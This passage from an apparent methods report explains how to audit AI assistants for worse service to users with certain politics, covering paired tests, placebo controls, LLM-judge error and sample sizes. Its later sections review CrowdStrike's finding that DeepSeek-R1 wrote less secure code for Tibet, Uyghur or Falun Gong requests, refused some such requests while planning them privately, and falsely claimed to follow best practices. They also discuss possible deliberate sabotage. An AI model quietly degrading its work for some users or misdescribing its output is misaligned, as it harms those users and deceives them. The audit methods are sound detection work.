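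Recent audits of political treatment use several of these designs. Timoneda's scripted conversations come closest to a sock puppet audit, and the Princeton study of election answers in 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts was a crowdsourced audit. Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran 323 sock puppet experiments on TikTok before the 2024 US election, training new accounts on either Republican or Democratic videos. The Republican accounts then received about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their side than the Democratic accounts did. The researchers could detect this asymmetry only because they had built accounts for both parties. The finding concerns which videos TikTok recommended and doesn't mean that TikTok worked less well for Democrats.

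When a task has a right answer, an auditor can also compare error rates between groups without using paired tests. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and ran them through three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The comparison showed that the products worked worse for some people, which is what an auditor checking for worse service based on political views wants to find out, but it could not show why.

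The systems came from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ (Algorithmic Justice League, *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*). Within seven months, all three had released updates, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The follow-up test in *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) included two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's system still misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%. Public naming probably prompted the improvements, although nobody had chosen at random which companies to name.

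Experiments on Facebook's advertising looked more closely at causes. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job ads with the same budget and target audience, and let Facebook's system choose which members of that audience saw them. Ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was about 90% male, while ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was about 85% female. Because the system learns from clicks, the researchers tested whether users' reactions explained the skew by running other ads with almost completely transparent pictures, which looked blank to people but which software could still analyse. The audiences remained skewed, which pointed to Facebook's automated image analysis as a cause.

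A later study by many of the same researchers found that Facebook delivered political ads more readily to users whose politics matched the ad's, and charged campaigns more to reach users on the other side. In 2022 its parent company, Meta, settled a case with the US Justice Department over housing ads and agreed to build a system to reduce skews in their delivery. The transparent pictures in the earlier study suggest a useful technique for AI audits. If auditors change something that only the machine can detect, any resulting difference can't come from how people reacted to the change.

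### Two cases of hidden slowing

Auditors have already caught companies imposing delays selectively. Researchers at Northeastern University built an app called Wehe to test whether internet providers slow down particular services. The app replays recorded traffic from a service such as YouTube between the user's phone and a test server. It then sends a copy with the same amount of data and the same timing, but with the content scrambled so that the provider's equipment can't recognise it. If the recognisable version is repeatedly slower, the provider is treating it differently.

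In a 2019 study, the Wehe researchers analysed more than a million tests by some 126,000 users and identified 30 providers in seven countries that slowed certain traffic. US mobile carriers slowed video at all hours, so they were not just responding to congestion. Arcep, the French telecoms regulator, launched the Wehe app in France in November 2018. Wehe is close to an ideal paired test because it sends both versions over the same connection within minutes of each other. It can't show why a provider slows a service, and it only covers services whose traffic the researchers have recorded.

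In August 2023 the Washington Post measured a delay of about five seconds on links from X, formerly Twitter, to certain websites, including the New York Times, Reuters, Facebook, Bluesky and Substack. X's owner, Elon Musk, had publicly attacked several of them. Links to most other sites opened almost at once. X passes every link through its own shortening service, t.co, and timing that step separately showed that the delay occurred there, not at the destination sites. The delays began to disappear within hours of the Post's story, but some weeks later the news organisation The Markup still found delays averaging about two and a half seconds on links to Facebook, Instagram, Bluesky and Substack.

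X delayed links based on where they led, not who clicked them, so any user could detect the delay with a stopwatch. If X had delayed the links only for users with certain views, everyone else's measurements would have looked normal. To detect the delay, the Post's reporters would have needed both accounts that expressed those views and accounts that didn't.

### Rules for testing an AI product

An auditor of an AI product should choose at random which identity goes with which request, account, device and time of day. Pan and Zhang sent their three résumés on different days in random order, so that no applicant always came first. Timing also matters with AI products, because companies update them without notice and their servers slow down when busy. If all the critic's requests went out in the evening and all the supporter's in the morning, a slowdown at a busy time of day could look like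 political discrimination.

The task has to be worded identically for both users. The easiest way to ensure this is to put the viewpoint signal somewhere else, such as in an earlier message or a saved memory. If a critic asks for help with a letter of protest and a supporter asks for help with a letter of thanks, they have set different tasks, and no comparison of the results can show whether a difference comes from the task or from the user's views.

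Besides the two opposing views, the audit needs an arm with no added signal and an arm with a placebo signal, an extra detail that is as long and as irrelevant as the political one but has no political meaning. Pan and Zhang's comic book club was a placebo. An arm with no signal shows how the product normally performs, but it can't serve as the only control, since any extra sentence may distract a language model or make its answer longer. The effect of politics is the difference between the political arm and the placebo:

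effect of view A = E[Q | task, placebo] − E[Q | task, view A]

A positive number means worse service for people with view A. If the auditor calculates the same quantity for view B and subtracts it, the placebo cancels out and leaves the gap between the two camps. So a four-arm test measures the same gap as a two-arm test, and also shows which side is being treated unusually.

The opposing signals should be equally strong. "I can't stand the government" and "I suppose the government is doing all right" differ in intensity as well as direction, and an assistant might respond to the intensity. Pan and Zhang checked the strength of their signals by asking people to rate the applicants, and found that the two study groups shifted ratings of political loyalty by similar amounts in opposite directions.

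Each identity also needs several wordings. Butler and Broockman used only one name for each race, so any reaction legislators had to the name Jake Mueller for reasons other than race became part of their estimate. Pan and Zhang instead randomly varied the descriptions of each study group. Varying the wording matters more with language models, because small differences in phrasing can change their answers. If a gap appears with one wording of a view and disappears with four others, that wording probably caused the gap, rather than the view itself.

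Finding no gap means little unless the product detected the signal. Bertrand and Mullainathan asked people in Chicago what race they associated with each name, and dropped names that didn't reliably signal the intended race, such as Maurice and Jerome. For the housing study, independent coders judged each tester's race from their name and recorded voice, and in a separate assessment also from a photograph. Minority testers whose race was easier for coders to identify met more discrimination, so signals that housing agents miss can make a real gap look smaller.

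Asking the assistant what it has inferred about the user's politics is unreliable, but Butler and Broockman's emails suggest a better check. The researchers knew that legislators had noticed the political signal because each party favoured its own. An auditor could likewise ask an opinion question in a separate set of conversations. If the assistant shifts its answer towards the user's side, it has detected the signal. The absence of a shift is inconclusive, because a product could detect a user's politics without accommodating them.

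Finally, the auditor should write down the main comparison, the measure of quality and the grounds for discarding a result before sending the first request, and publish the plan with a date. With enough tasks, signals and measures to choose from, almost any product will show a gap somewhere by chance. Gift and Gift did not register their analysis in advance, which was common at the time, so readers have to trust that they would have reported the same comparison whatever it showed. A company accused of political discrimination is unlikely to trust an auditor in that way.

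### A test of a home assistant

Suppose an auditor suspects the smart speaker from the dinner example. Only one of the neighbours complained there, so the two differed in mood as well as subject. A better test uses four identities. On Monday, one complains about the government, another about the opposition and a third about a football referee, all at similar length and with similar anger, while the fourth says nothing. On Tuesday, the auditor plays the same recorded request to every speaker, so the requests can't differ in accent, tone or speed.

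The full test varies the following:

- **Identity:** critic of the government, critic of the opposition, critic of the referee (the placebo), no signal.
- **Wording:** five versions of each complaint. The arm with no signal has none, so the auditor runs it as often as the others.
- **Task:** a week of dinners for a child with a nut allergy, a medicine schedule, an explanation of an electricity bill, a heating timetable, directions to a late-night pharmacy, and a short computer program.
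- **Route:** the complaint comes either the day before, so that only saved memory can carry it over, or just before the request in the same conversation.
- **Repetition:** ten runs of every combination.

That makes 4 × 5 × 6 × 2 × 10 = 2,400 requests, or 50 for each combination of identity, task and route. Whether 50 is enough depends on the size of the gap and how much the answers vary. Each run should start from a new account, or at least a cleared memory, because otherwise a complaint made under one identity might affect the speaker's answers to another. New accounts are safer, since deleting a visible memory may not delete everything the company has stored.

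For the dinner task, the measure could be the share of plans without nuts. These three sets of results are invented.

| No signal | Referee | Opposition | Government | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 97% | 97% | 90% | Critics of the government get worse plans |
| 98% | 97% | 90% | 90% | Critics of either side get worse plans |
| 98% | 90% | 90% | 90% | Any complaint leads to worse plans |

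The gap between the government's critics and the arm with no signal is 8 points in all three rows. An auditor with only those two arms would report political discrimination each time, and would be wrong about the last row. An auditor who compared only the two political camps would find nothing in the second row, as in the Swedish experiment, and would miss the discrimination there.

The two routes help locate the cause. If the gap appears only when the complaint comes in the same conversation, the speaker's memory is probably not involved. If it also appears a day later, the product has stored information from Monday. Neither result shows whether the condition is in the model, the router or the system prompt.

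### Does the signal carry more than politics?

Critics of correspondence tests have long objected that employers can infer more than race from a name. The name Lakisha might also suggest a poorer family, and employers might be reacting to that. The same objection applies to AI audits, because a complaint about the government can suggest the user's region, age, class or education, especially if it contains dialect or slang. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models gave less accurate answers to users whose biographies described little education. If an auditor gave the government's critic worse grammar than its supporter, the grammar could therefore cause a gap in accuracy unrelated to politics.

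Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether employers were responding to the social background a name suggests rather than to race. Using birth records, they compared the average education of mothers who had chosen each first name with how often employers called, and found little relation. They had signalled race through names rather than membership of minority organisations because they thought memberships would convey more than race. Few first names identify a party, so political auditors usually have to use signals like the memberships that Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided.

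Another reply is to measure what else the signal conveys. Pan and Zhang asked 320 people to rate the applicants in their study on 17 traits besides political conformity. On 11 of these, including academic merit and leadership, neither study group differed clearly from the comic book club. The two political applicants differed from each other on three traits. People saw the student of Western philosophy as more creative, less conservative and better at critical thinking. These differences were much smaller than the difference in perceived political conformity, and employers would presumably welcome at least two of the traits, so they don't explain well why that applicant got fewer callbacks.

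Auditors can also state the trait they suspect is being inferred. Republican legislators might have ignored DeShawn because they assumed he was a Democrat. When the emails didn't name a party, these legislators were 8.1 percentage points less likely to answer DeShawn than Jake. When both senders named the same party, the gap was 4.8 points. Butler and Broockman conclude that assumptions about party may explain about 40% of the original gap, though the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. In an AI audit, every identity could mention the same town, job and schooling, so that the assistant is less likely to infer them from the complaint.

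Whether an assistant reacted to a user's politics or to their region matters for the accusation, because a company that gives worse service to speakers of rural dialects has a different fault from one that gives worse service to dissenters, and will need a different repair. A user who gets a dangerous dinner plan is no better off if the cause was their region, and Butler and Broockman make a similar point about the people who received no reply.

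The cleanest political signal is a sentence in which only the name of the party changes, so that grammar, length and mood stay the same. But people seldom talk like that, and a hidden condition that depends on months of conversation might not respond to it. A long, realistic history is more likely to trigger such a condition, but it also reveals more about the user's other traits. An auditor should use both. If the gap appears with the single sentence, class and dialect are unlikely to explain it. If it appears only with the long histories, politics is one of several possible explanations, and the auditor should then give the same histories to new identities with the political remarks removed.

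## Measuring service quality and telling a real gap from noise

A paired test gives the auditor two sets of answers to the same requests. To find D, the auditor has to score each answer and then test whether the difference in average score is larger than chance would produce. Mistakes in either step can hide a real gap or create a false one.

### What to measure

The safest measures are those a computer can check by a fixed rule. For *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave 1,055 programming problems to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the nationality, gender and experience of the developer it was supposedly helping. A solution counted as correct only if it passed every hidden test. For the dinner plans, a program could search the ingredients for nuts, provided its list of search terms included foods like marzipan and praline.

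A fixed check catches only the problems its designers anticipated, so a program can pass every test and still store passwords unprotected. Security scanners look for known dangerous patterns, such as weak encryption, but can miss a login page that never checks the password. Some automatic scores are also affected by things other than quality. Gemini's code scored 75.6 for ease of maintenance when the prompt described no developer, and 65.8 when it described a junior female developer from Spain. But the model often added text in the developer's own language, and Gupta and colleagues warn that the extra lines may have distorted the score.

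Refusals are easy to undercount. A program that searches for stock apologies will miss a friendly reply that recommends a dietitian instead of suggesting the dinners the user asked for. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used a language model to sort each response into one of six categories, including compliance, refusal and a request for clarification. An auditor could add a category for answers that stay on the subject but don't do the task.

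Refused tasks also produce no output to score. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Suppose 20% of the programs it did write had serious flaws, compared with 19% of those it wrote for ordinary users, whom it never refused. The flaw rates would be almost the same, yet only 44% of the Falun Gong requests would have produced code without serious flaws, compared with 81% of the others. Auditors should therefore also report the share of all requests that got a usable answer.

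Unfinished answers cause the same problem. Gupta and colleagues had to discard a fifth of the answers from a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, mostly because it reached its length limit while still reasoning. Three quarters of the discarded answers were on hard problems. The prompt with no developer lost 275 of its 1,055 answers, while each of the other prompts lost between 177 and 228, so the remaining answers no longer covered the same problems for every prompt.

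Answer length is easy to measure but is a poor guide to quality, since a short answer may be the better one. An auditor can learn more by counting the items the user asked for, such as seven dinners with ingredient quantities. Longer answers take longer to arrive, so an auditor who times replies should record the wait for the first word as well as for the last. A few very long waits can dominate an average, so the median and the share of waits over, say, ten seconds are more informative.

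### Using a model as the judge

Auditors often use another language model to judge whether an explanation of an electricity bill is clear, because no fixed check can do this and human experts are too slow and expensive to read thousands of explanations. Auditors can calculate how the judge model's mistakes affect the measured gap.

A judge that looks for flawed answers has two error rates. Its sensitivity is the share of flawed answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. If the true share of flawed answers is *r*, the judge will report

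measured rate = *r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this relation to recover the true rate from the measured one. For an audit, the more useful step is to subtract one group's measured rate from the other's. If the judge makes the same errors for both groups, most of the formula cancels:

measured gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

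With both at 90%, a true gap of 8.2 percentage points appears as 6.6, and detecting it takes about 740 responses per group instead of about 410.

Unequal errors are worse, because they can create a gap where none exists. Suppose 19% of answers are flawed for critics and supporters alike, and the judge catches 90% of the flaws in both groups. If it wrongly flags 10% of the sound answers to supporters and 15% of those to critics, the measured flaw rates are 25.2% for supporters and 29.3% for critics. Collecting more answers only makes this false gap of 4 points look more certain.

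Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this when comparing two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but an LLM judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and the margin of error excluded zero. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates increased the apparent deficit to 33 points. Only a correction that used human-checked answers from each model separately showed Gemma 3 ahead, but it overstated the lead.

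LLM judges can agree well with human raters overall and still score some topics too high or too low. For *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) had a panel of six models score 860 student essays on four topics. The panel's agreement with human raters was "substantial" by the usual standard, but its scores showed a highly significant difference between topics that trained human raters' scores did not. The panel scored essays on one topic slightly too high and essays on another slightly too low.

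Arawjo recommends correcting the judge with a random sample of answers that people have also scored, without knowing which group each came from. The auditor does this for each group:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample)

The final margin of error has to include the uncertainty from the human sample, so the method saves less human scoring than it seems to. If the judge only just meets the recommended standard, 30 human scores and 300 machine scores per group together give about as much information as 47 human scores. Even with a much better judge and unlimited machine scores, an audit that needs 411 responses per group would still need people to score roughly 160 of them. This is a strong reason to choose tasks that can be checked automatically.

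It is less clear how much the choice of judge matters. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributed 43.8% of the uncertainty in a safety benchmark's average score to differences between three judges. Scoring more answers with the same judge would not reduce that uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the judge accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variation in a comparison. But Kaplan had one judge score the same answers twice, which reveals inconsistency but not mistakes the judge makes every time. Kaplan argues that such mistakes mostly cancel when the same judge scores both sides. That holds if the mistakes are equal on both sides, but Fiedler's biology questions show that they may not be. Repeating the main comparison with a judge from another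 company would be sensible.

### Hiding the user's politics from the judge

If a judge model is shown which answers went to government critics, it might score them lower and create the gap the auditor is looking for. No study here tested political labels on judges, but other irrelevant labels have large effects. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) gave six models pairs of answers, labelled one as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points. GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned the dates, so reading a judge's explanations won't reliably reveal the problem.

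These judges are now old, but newer ones have a similar weakness. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports an experiment with texts of matched quality in which the label stating a text's source significantly changed the scores, but the actual source did not.

The judge in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* saw only the response, with no information about the model or the experimental condition. That may not be enough if the response itself reveals the user's group. About two thirds of Gemini's answers in the developer experiment contained a greeting from a particular culture, such as "Hola" or "Namaste". An auditor should remove greetings and any mention of the user's views before scoring, then ask a separate model to guess which group each answer came from. If that model guesses better than chance, the judge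 could also infer the group.

A judge comparing two answers side by side can also be swayed by their order. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that judges reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the answers were swapped. The judges also favoured answers from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. If the answer given to the critic always came second, the effect of answer order could be mistaken for political discrimination.

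### How many responses an audit needs

Suppose a product gives flawed answers to a share *r*₁ of one group's requests and *r*₂ of the other's. The number of independent responses that the auditor needs from each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*r*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)] / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The square brackets contain the variation due to chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample size.

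CrowdStrike reported flaw rates of 19% and 27.2% in DeepSeek's code. For these, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.352 / 0.00672, or about 411 responses per group. (A common variant, which uses the average of the two rates in part of the calculation, gives 414.)

Making many comparisons raises the number. An auditor who makes 120 comparisons at the 5% level should expect six false alarms from a product that treats everyone alike. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which replaces 1.96 in the formula with 3.53.

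| Flawed answers in the two groups | Number of comparisons | Responses per group |
|---|---|---|
| 19% and 27.2% | 1 | about 411 |
| 19% and 27.2% | 120 | about 1,000 |
| 19% and 21% | 1 | about 6,300 |
| 1% and 3% | 1 | about 770 |
| 2% and 10% | 1 | about 134 |

The third and fourth rows have the same gap of 2 points, but the fourth needs only about an eighth as many responses. Auditors can therefore save a lot of work by choosing tasks that the product almost always gets right.

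The last row matches the invented dinner plans for the smart speaker. With the proposed 50 runs per combination of identity, task and route, the test would miss a gap this size more than half the time if it used only the dinner task. Combining the results from all six tasks could reveal the gap if the speaker did worse on all of them.

### Checking the published coding test

For each of 121 versions of the system prompt, CrowdStrike sent 50 coding tasks five times each, which gives 250 responses per version. The flaw rate was 19% when the prompt named no organisation or place, and 27.2% when it said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Dividing the gap by its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in it, gives

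z = 0.082 / √(0.231 × 0.769 × 2/250) ≈ 2.2

where 0.231 is the average of the two rates. If the two versions had the same true flaw rate, a gap this large would occur about 3% of the time. On its own, the comparison passes the usual 5% test. But there were 120 versions to compare with the plain prompt, and chance alone could produce three or four gaps like this one. After a Bonferroni correction z would have to exceed 3.53, so this comparison would not survive. CrowdStrike reports that several of the added phrases had statistically significant effects, but doesn't name the test or mention a correction.

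The calculation also treats the 250 responses as independent, although they came from only 50 tasks. The five responses to a task tend to be similar in quality, because flaws are more likely on some tasks than on others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

On the other hand, both versions of the prompt used the same tasks, and comparing results task by task removes the effect of some tasks being harder than others. In the developer experiment, Gemini solved 67.6% of the problems when the prompt mentioned no developer and 64.0% when it mentioned a junior non-binary developer from India. If the two prompts had been tested on different problems, z would be only 1.7. But they were tested on the same problems and gave different outcomes on just 118, and on 78 of those Gemini succeeded only with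 the prompt that mentioned no developer. A test based on these disagreements gives z ≈ 3.5. An unpaired test would need about four times as many problems to reach the same z.

CrowdStrike's article doesn't give figures for each task, so we can't tell whether pairing would strengthen or weaken its result. If half of the variation in flaws comes from differences between tasks, a correlation of 0.9 between the tasks' risks under the two prompts would raise z to about 2.5, while a correlation of 0.5 would lower it to 1.6.

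More tasks would have been better than more repeats. In one of Miller's worked examples, a 198-question test can detect a gap as small as 13.2 points if each model answers every question once, or 7.5 points if each answers every question ten times. By the same formula, asking ten times as many questions once each would lower this to about 4.2 points.

Every comparison also used the same plain prompt, whose 19% rate came from at most 250 responses and could easily be off by 5 points. If that rate was too low by chance, all 120 other versions would look worse than they were. The developer experiment has the same weakness, since it ran each prompt, including the plain one, only once per problem. All 18 descriptions scored below the plain prompt, and eight of the differences were significant at the 5% level before correction, but only the one for the Indian developer remained significant after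 a Bonferroni correction. An auditor who uses one control for many comparisons should give it many more runs than the other conditions.

The judge's accuracy is another source of doubt. It was 91% on 85 responses that one person had also scored, but with a sample that small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 95%. The 85 responses were chosen at random and averaged fewer than one per version of the prompt, too few to show whether the judge made different errors on code for Tibet.

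Pooling related signals would make a stronger test. CrowdStrike combined places and groups with various kinds of organisation, so it could compare all the prompts that mentioned Tibet with the same prompts without Tibet. If ten such pairs had the same rates as the published example, z would be about 6.9 before allowing for repeated tasks. That would be very hard to attribute to chance, and it would need no correction for multiple comparisons if Tibet were the only comparison chosen in advance.

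The published example may also overstate the effect if CrowdStrike chose it because it stood out. Kaplan had this problem when testing how training on harmful medical advice changed a model's behaviour. A preliminary run showed a drop of about 18 points on one measure, but the drop was 12 with new questions. An auditor who finds a striking gap among many comparisons should test that comparison again on new tasks.

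### Faults that occur only some of the time

If a payload takes effect in only a fraction *p* of cases, the gap is multiplied by *p* and the sample needed by about 1/*p*². If DeepSeek's extra flaws appeared only half the time, the gap would fall from 8.2 to 4.1 points, and the audit would need about 1,550 responses per group instead of 411. If they appeared one time in ten, it would need about 36,500 per group. If the product also guessed users' politics with only 80% accuracy, the sample needed would nearly triple.

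A gap is much easier to detect when the failure being measured rarely happens by accident. For example, the speaker, with the same 80% accuracy, might put nuts into 1% of the plans for people it classifies as critics. If nuts never got in for any other reason, they would appear in 0.8% of plans for real critics and 0.2% of plans for supporters. About 2,200 plans per group would probably be enough to reveal the difference.

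It is better to spread the test over many tasks and dates than to repeat the same requests. Repetition will eventually expose a payload that acts at random, but if the payload acts only on certain tasks or at weekends, an auditor could repeat the wrong request thousands of times and find nothing.

When an audit finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the true failure rate. If the rate is *r*, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*, so after 300 clean trials we can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials.

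The rule assumes independent trials and a perfect check. If the judge misses one failure in five, the limit after 300 clean trials is 1.25%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers a test of whether a failure rate is below a chosen threshold when the judge makes mistakes. The test uses a small human-scored sample to estimate how often the judge is wrong. The limit also applies only to the signals the auditor tried. An auditor who finds no failures in 300 dinner plans for people who complained about the government still hasn't tested how the speaker treats someone it recognises by voice.

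### Reporting that there is no gap

A test that fails to find a gap may have been too small. To report that a product treats both groups alike, an auditor needs an equivalence test, in which the starting assumption is that a meaningful gap exists, and the data must rule it out. The auditor chooses the largest gap that would be too small to matter, such as 3 percentage points in either direction, and calculates a 90% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true gap. If the whole range lies between −3 and +3, they can report that there is no meaningful gap. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the auditor tests each limit separately at the 5% level.

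If CrowdStrike had found a flaw rate of exactly 19% under both prompts, with 250 independent responses each, the interval for the difference would still run from about −5.8 to +5.8 points. That is too wide to support a claim that the two rates are within 3 points of each other. The test would need about 2,900 responses per prompt to have an 80% chance of supporting that claim when no gap exists.

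The auditor should choose the margin before seeing the results and base it on the task. A 3-point gap in how often the assistant finds the quickest route to a pharmacy may be tolerable, but the same gap in how often it puts nuts in a child's dinner is not. With a very large sample, a gap can be clearly different from zero and still fall inside the margin, in which case the auditor should report both facts.

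A finding of little or no gap holds only for the settings tested. Kaplan trained one model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and a copy only on correct advice, then measured how often each declined resources or powers it didn't need. The difference was 1.2 points when the models could reason before answering, with a 95% interval within 4 points of zero, but 30 points with reasoning switched off. A company might turn reasoning down to save money, so an auditor should test each setting that customers are likely to get.

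### Testing every release

Because companies keep updating their products, a clean audit soon goes out of date, but testing every release raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of one, an auditor who tests 12 releases of a fair product has a 46% chance of reporting a gap at least once. To limit this risk, the auditor can divide the 5% among the planned tests, or treat the first alarm as a reason to run a new, larger test. They shouldn't check the results every day and stop as soon as z passes 1.96, because chance fluctuations will often push it past that threshold.

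Each round should include a null test, in which the auditor compares two sets of answers given to the same identity, so that any difference between them is noise. *evalci* (2026), a paper introducing software for comparing test results, points out that a model can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. In Kaplan's null tests on 40 versions of two models, two samples from the same version typically differed by about 3 points, and the test raised a false alarm in two cases, as expected at the 5% level. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT accounts allowed a similar check, because each user asked every question twice under each memory setting. If the null test raises many more false alarms than it should, the auditor has probably underestimated the noise.

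An update may make the product better or worse for everyone, so the auditor should track D from one release to the next. Detecting a change in D takes about twice as many responses per round as detecting a gap of the same size in a single audit, because the errors of both rounds add up. The auditor also has to keep the judge the same. If the judge's maker updates it between rounds, its new errors could look like a change in the product, so the auditor should save the old answers and have the new judge rescore them.

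## What tests of chatbots and coding assistants have found

Most tests of how assistants treat different users measure either the quality of the work or whether the assistant refuses to do it. Tests of quality often use programming tasks, because a computer can check much of the result. Tests of refusal have mostly used political questions.

### Code for groups that China disfavours

The best-known evidence that an AI model does worse work for politically disfavoured people is CrowdStrike's November 2025 test of DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike tested the full model, whose weights are public, without the filters that DeepSeek may use in its app and API, so those filters can't explain the results.

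CrowdStrike put the political signal in the system prompt. The plain version described the model only as a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a type of organisation, a place or group, or both, so the code might be "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Some mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs, Falun Gong, the Islamic State or the USA. Each model received 30,250 prompts. A judge model rated each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). It was 91% accurate on a small sample that a person had also scored.

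CrowdStrike reports that DeepSeek wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with the plain prompt and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. It also reports that mentioning Falun Gong or the Uyghurs made the code significantly less secure, but doesn't give the rates.

In one example, the request was for code to handle PayPal transactions for a financial institution in Tibet. The model wrote secret values directly into the program, used an insecure method to read customers' data and produced invalid PHP code. Its response still included the claim that the program followed "PayPal's best practices". When the request left out Tibet and the financial institution, the model wrote a secure program that was ready to use.

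CrowdStrike also asked for a complete web app for Uyghurs. The app worked, but it never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the page for managing accounts. Every repetition had severe flaws, and 35% of the versions protected passwords badly or not at all. A website for a football fan club had flaws too, but CrowdStrike described them as much milder. The fan club request is only a rough placebo because the Uyghur prompt deliberately combined several sensitive terms, and the company gives no count of runs for either version.

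DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote it. DeepSeek's written reasoning sometimes included remarks such as "Falun Gong is a sensitive group. I should consider the ethical implications here." It would then plan the program in detail, often with pieces of code, but give the user only a stock apology. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because there was no external filter to stop the answer.

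### Doubts about the comparison

The Tibet result would not be statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The prompt also adds both an industrial control system and Tibet, so Tibet may not explain the whole gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, The Washington Post reported some of the company's figures in September 2025, including a flaw rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems in general. If that figure comes from the same set of tests, the control system accounts for 3.8 points of the 8.2-point gap and Tibet for only 4.4. With 250 responses per prompt, chance could easily produce a 4.4-point gap.

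The largest effect in those figures was for the Islamic State. DeepSeek refused 61% of requests for the group, and 42.1% of the code for the group's control systems was flawed. This gap is much harder to attribute to chance, but few people would want an assistant to write good software for a terrorist organisation, and Western models don't help the group either. The result shows that the intended user of a program can affect its quality, but it is weak evidence about how the model treats people with ordinary political views.

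Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike selected its most striking results, because it gives the flaw rate for one very specific scenario but no general rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet. Uren also notes that with the plain prompt, a Western open model wrote vulnerable code 16% of the time, compared with 19% for DeepSeek. But CrowdStrike's article doesn't give the Western models' flaw rates when the prompt mentioned Tibet or the Uyghurs. If those rates also rose, DeepSeek's political training would be an unlikely cause of the rise in its own flaw rate.

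Small changes to a prompt can also affect code quality. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers three models and five languages, and reports that changing a single character in a prompt can turn secure code into vulnerable code. Adding a phrase about Tibet changes many characters, so it could affect the code for reasons unrelated to politics. Repeating the prompt doesn't rule this out, because every run contains the same phrase.

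CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. It suggests that the flaws are a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". The model may have learned to associate names such as Falun Gong with bad qualities, and this association may have carried over into its code. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes two other explanations from the Washington Post report. DeepSeek may be sabotaging the work on government instructions, or its training data may contain worse code from places like Tibet. The flaw rates alone are consistent with all three explanations.

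### An attempt to repeat the result

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, an undated post by gersonkroiz, describes four attempts to find the same effect, none of which showed a noticeable difference. The first followed CrowdStrike's method with two of its main triggers and a control, using 20 tasks and five runs of each. The second replaced the five-point score with yes-or-no questions about particular flaws. The third tested whether the model became worse at solving programming problems in general. The fourth used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security benchmark that checks code with fixed rules instead of a judge model.

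The first attempt was too small to be conclusive. It had 100 responses per condition, which would give it only about a 28% chance of detecting a difference between true flaw rates of 19% and 27.2%. With 282 samples, the chance would be about 64%. In one run, the judge also rated 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. A commenter who read some of that code agreed that it was badly insecure. CrowdStrike had found flaws in only 19% of the same model's programs, so the two teams must have used very different tasks or standards.

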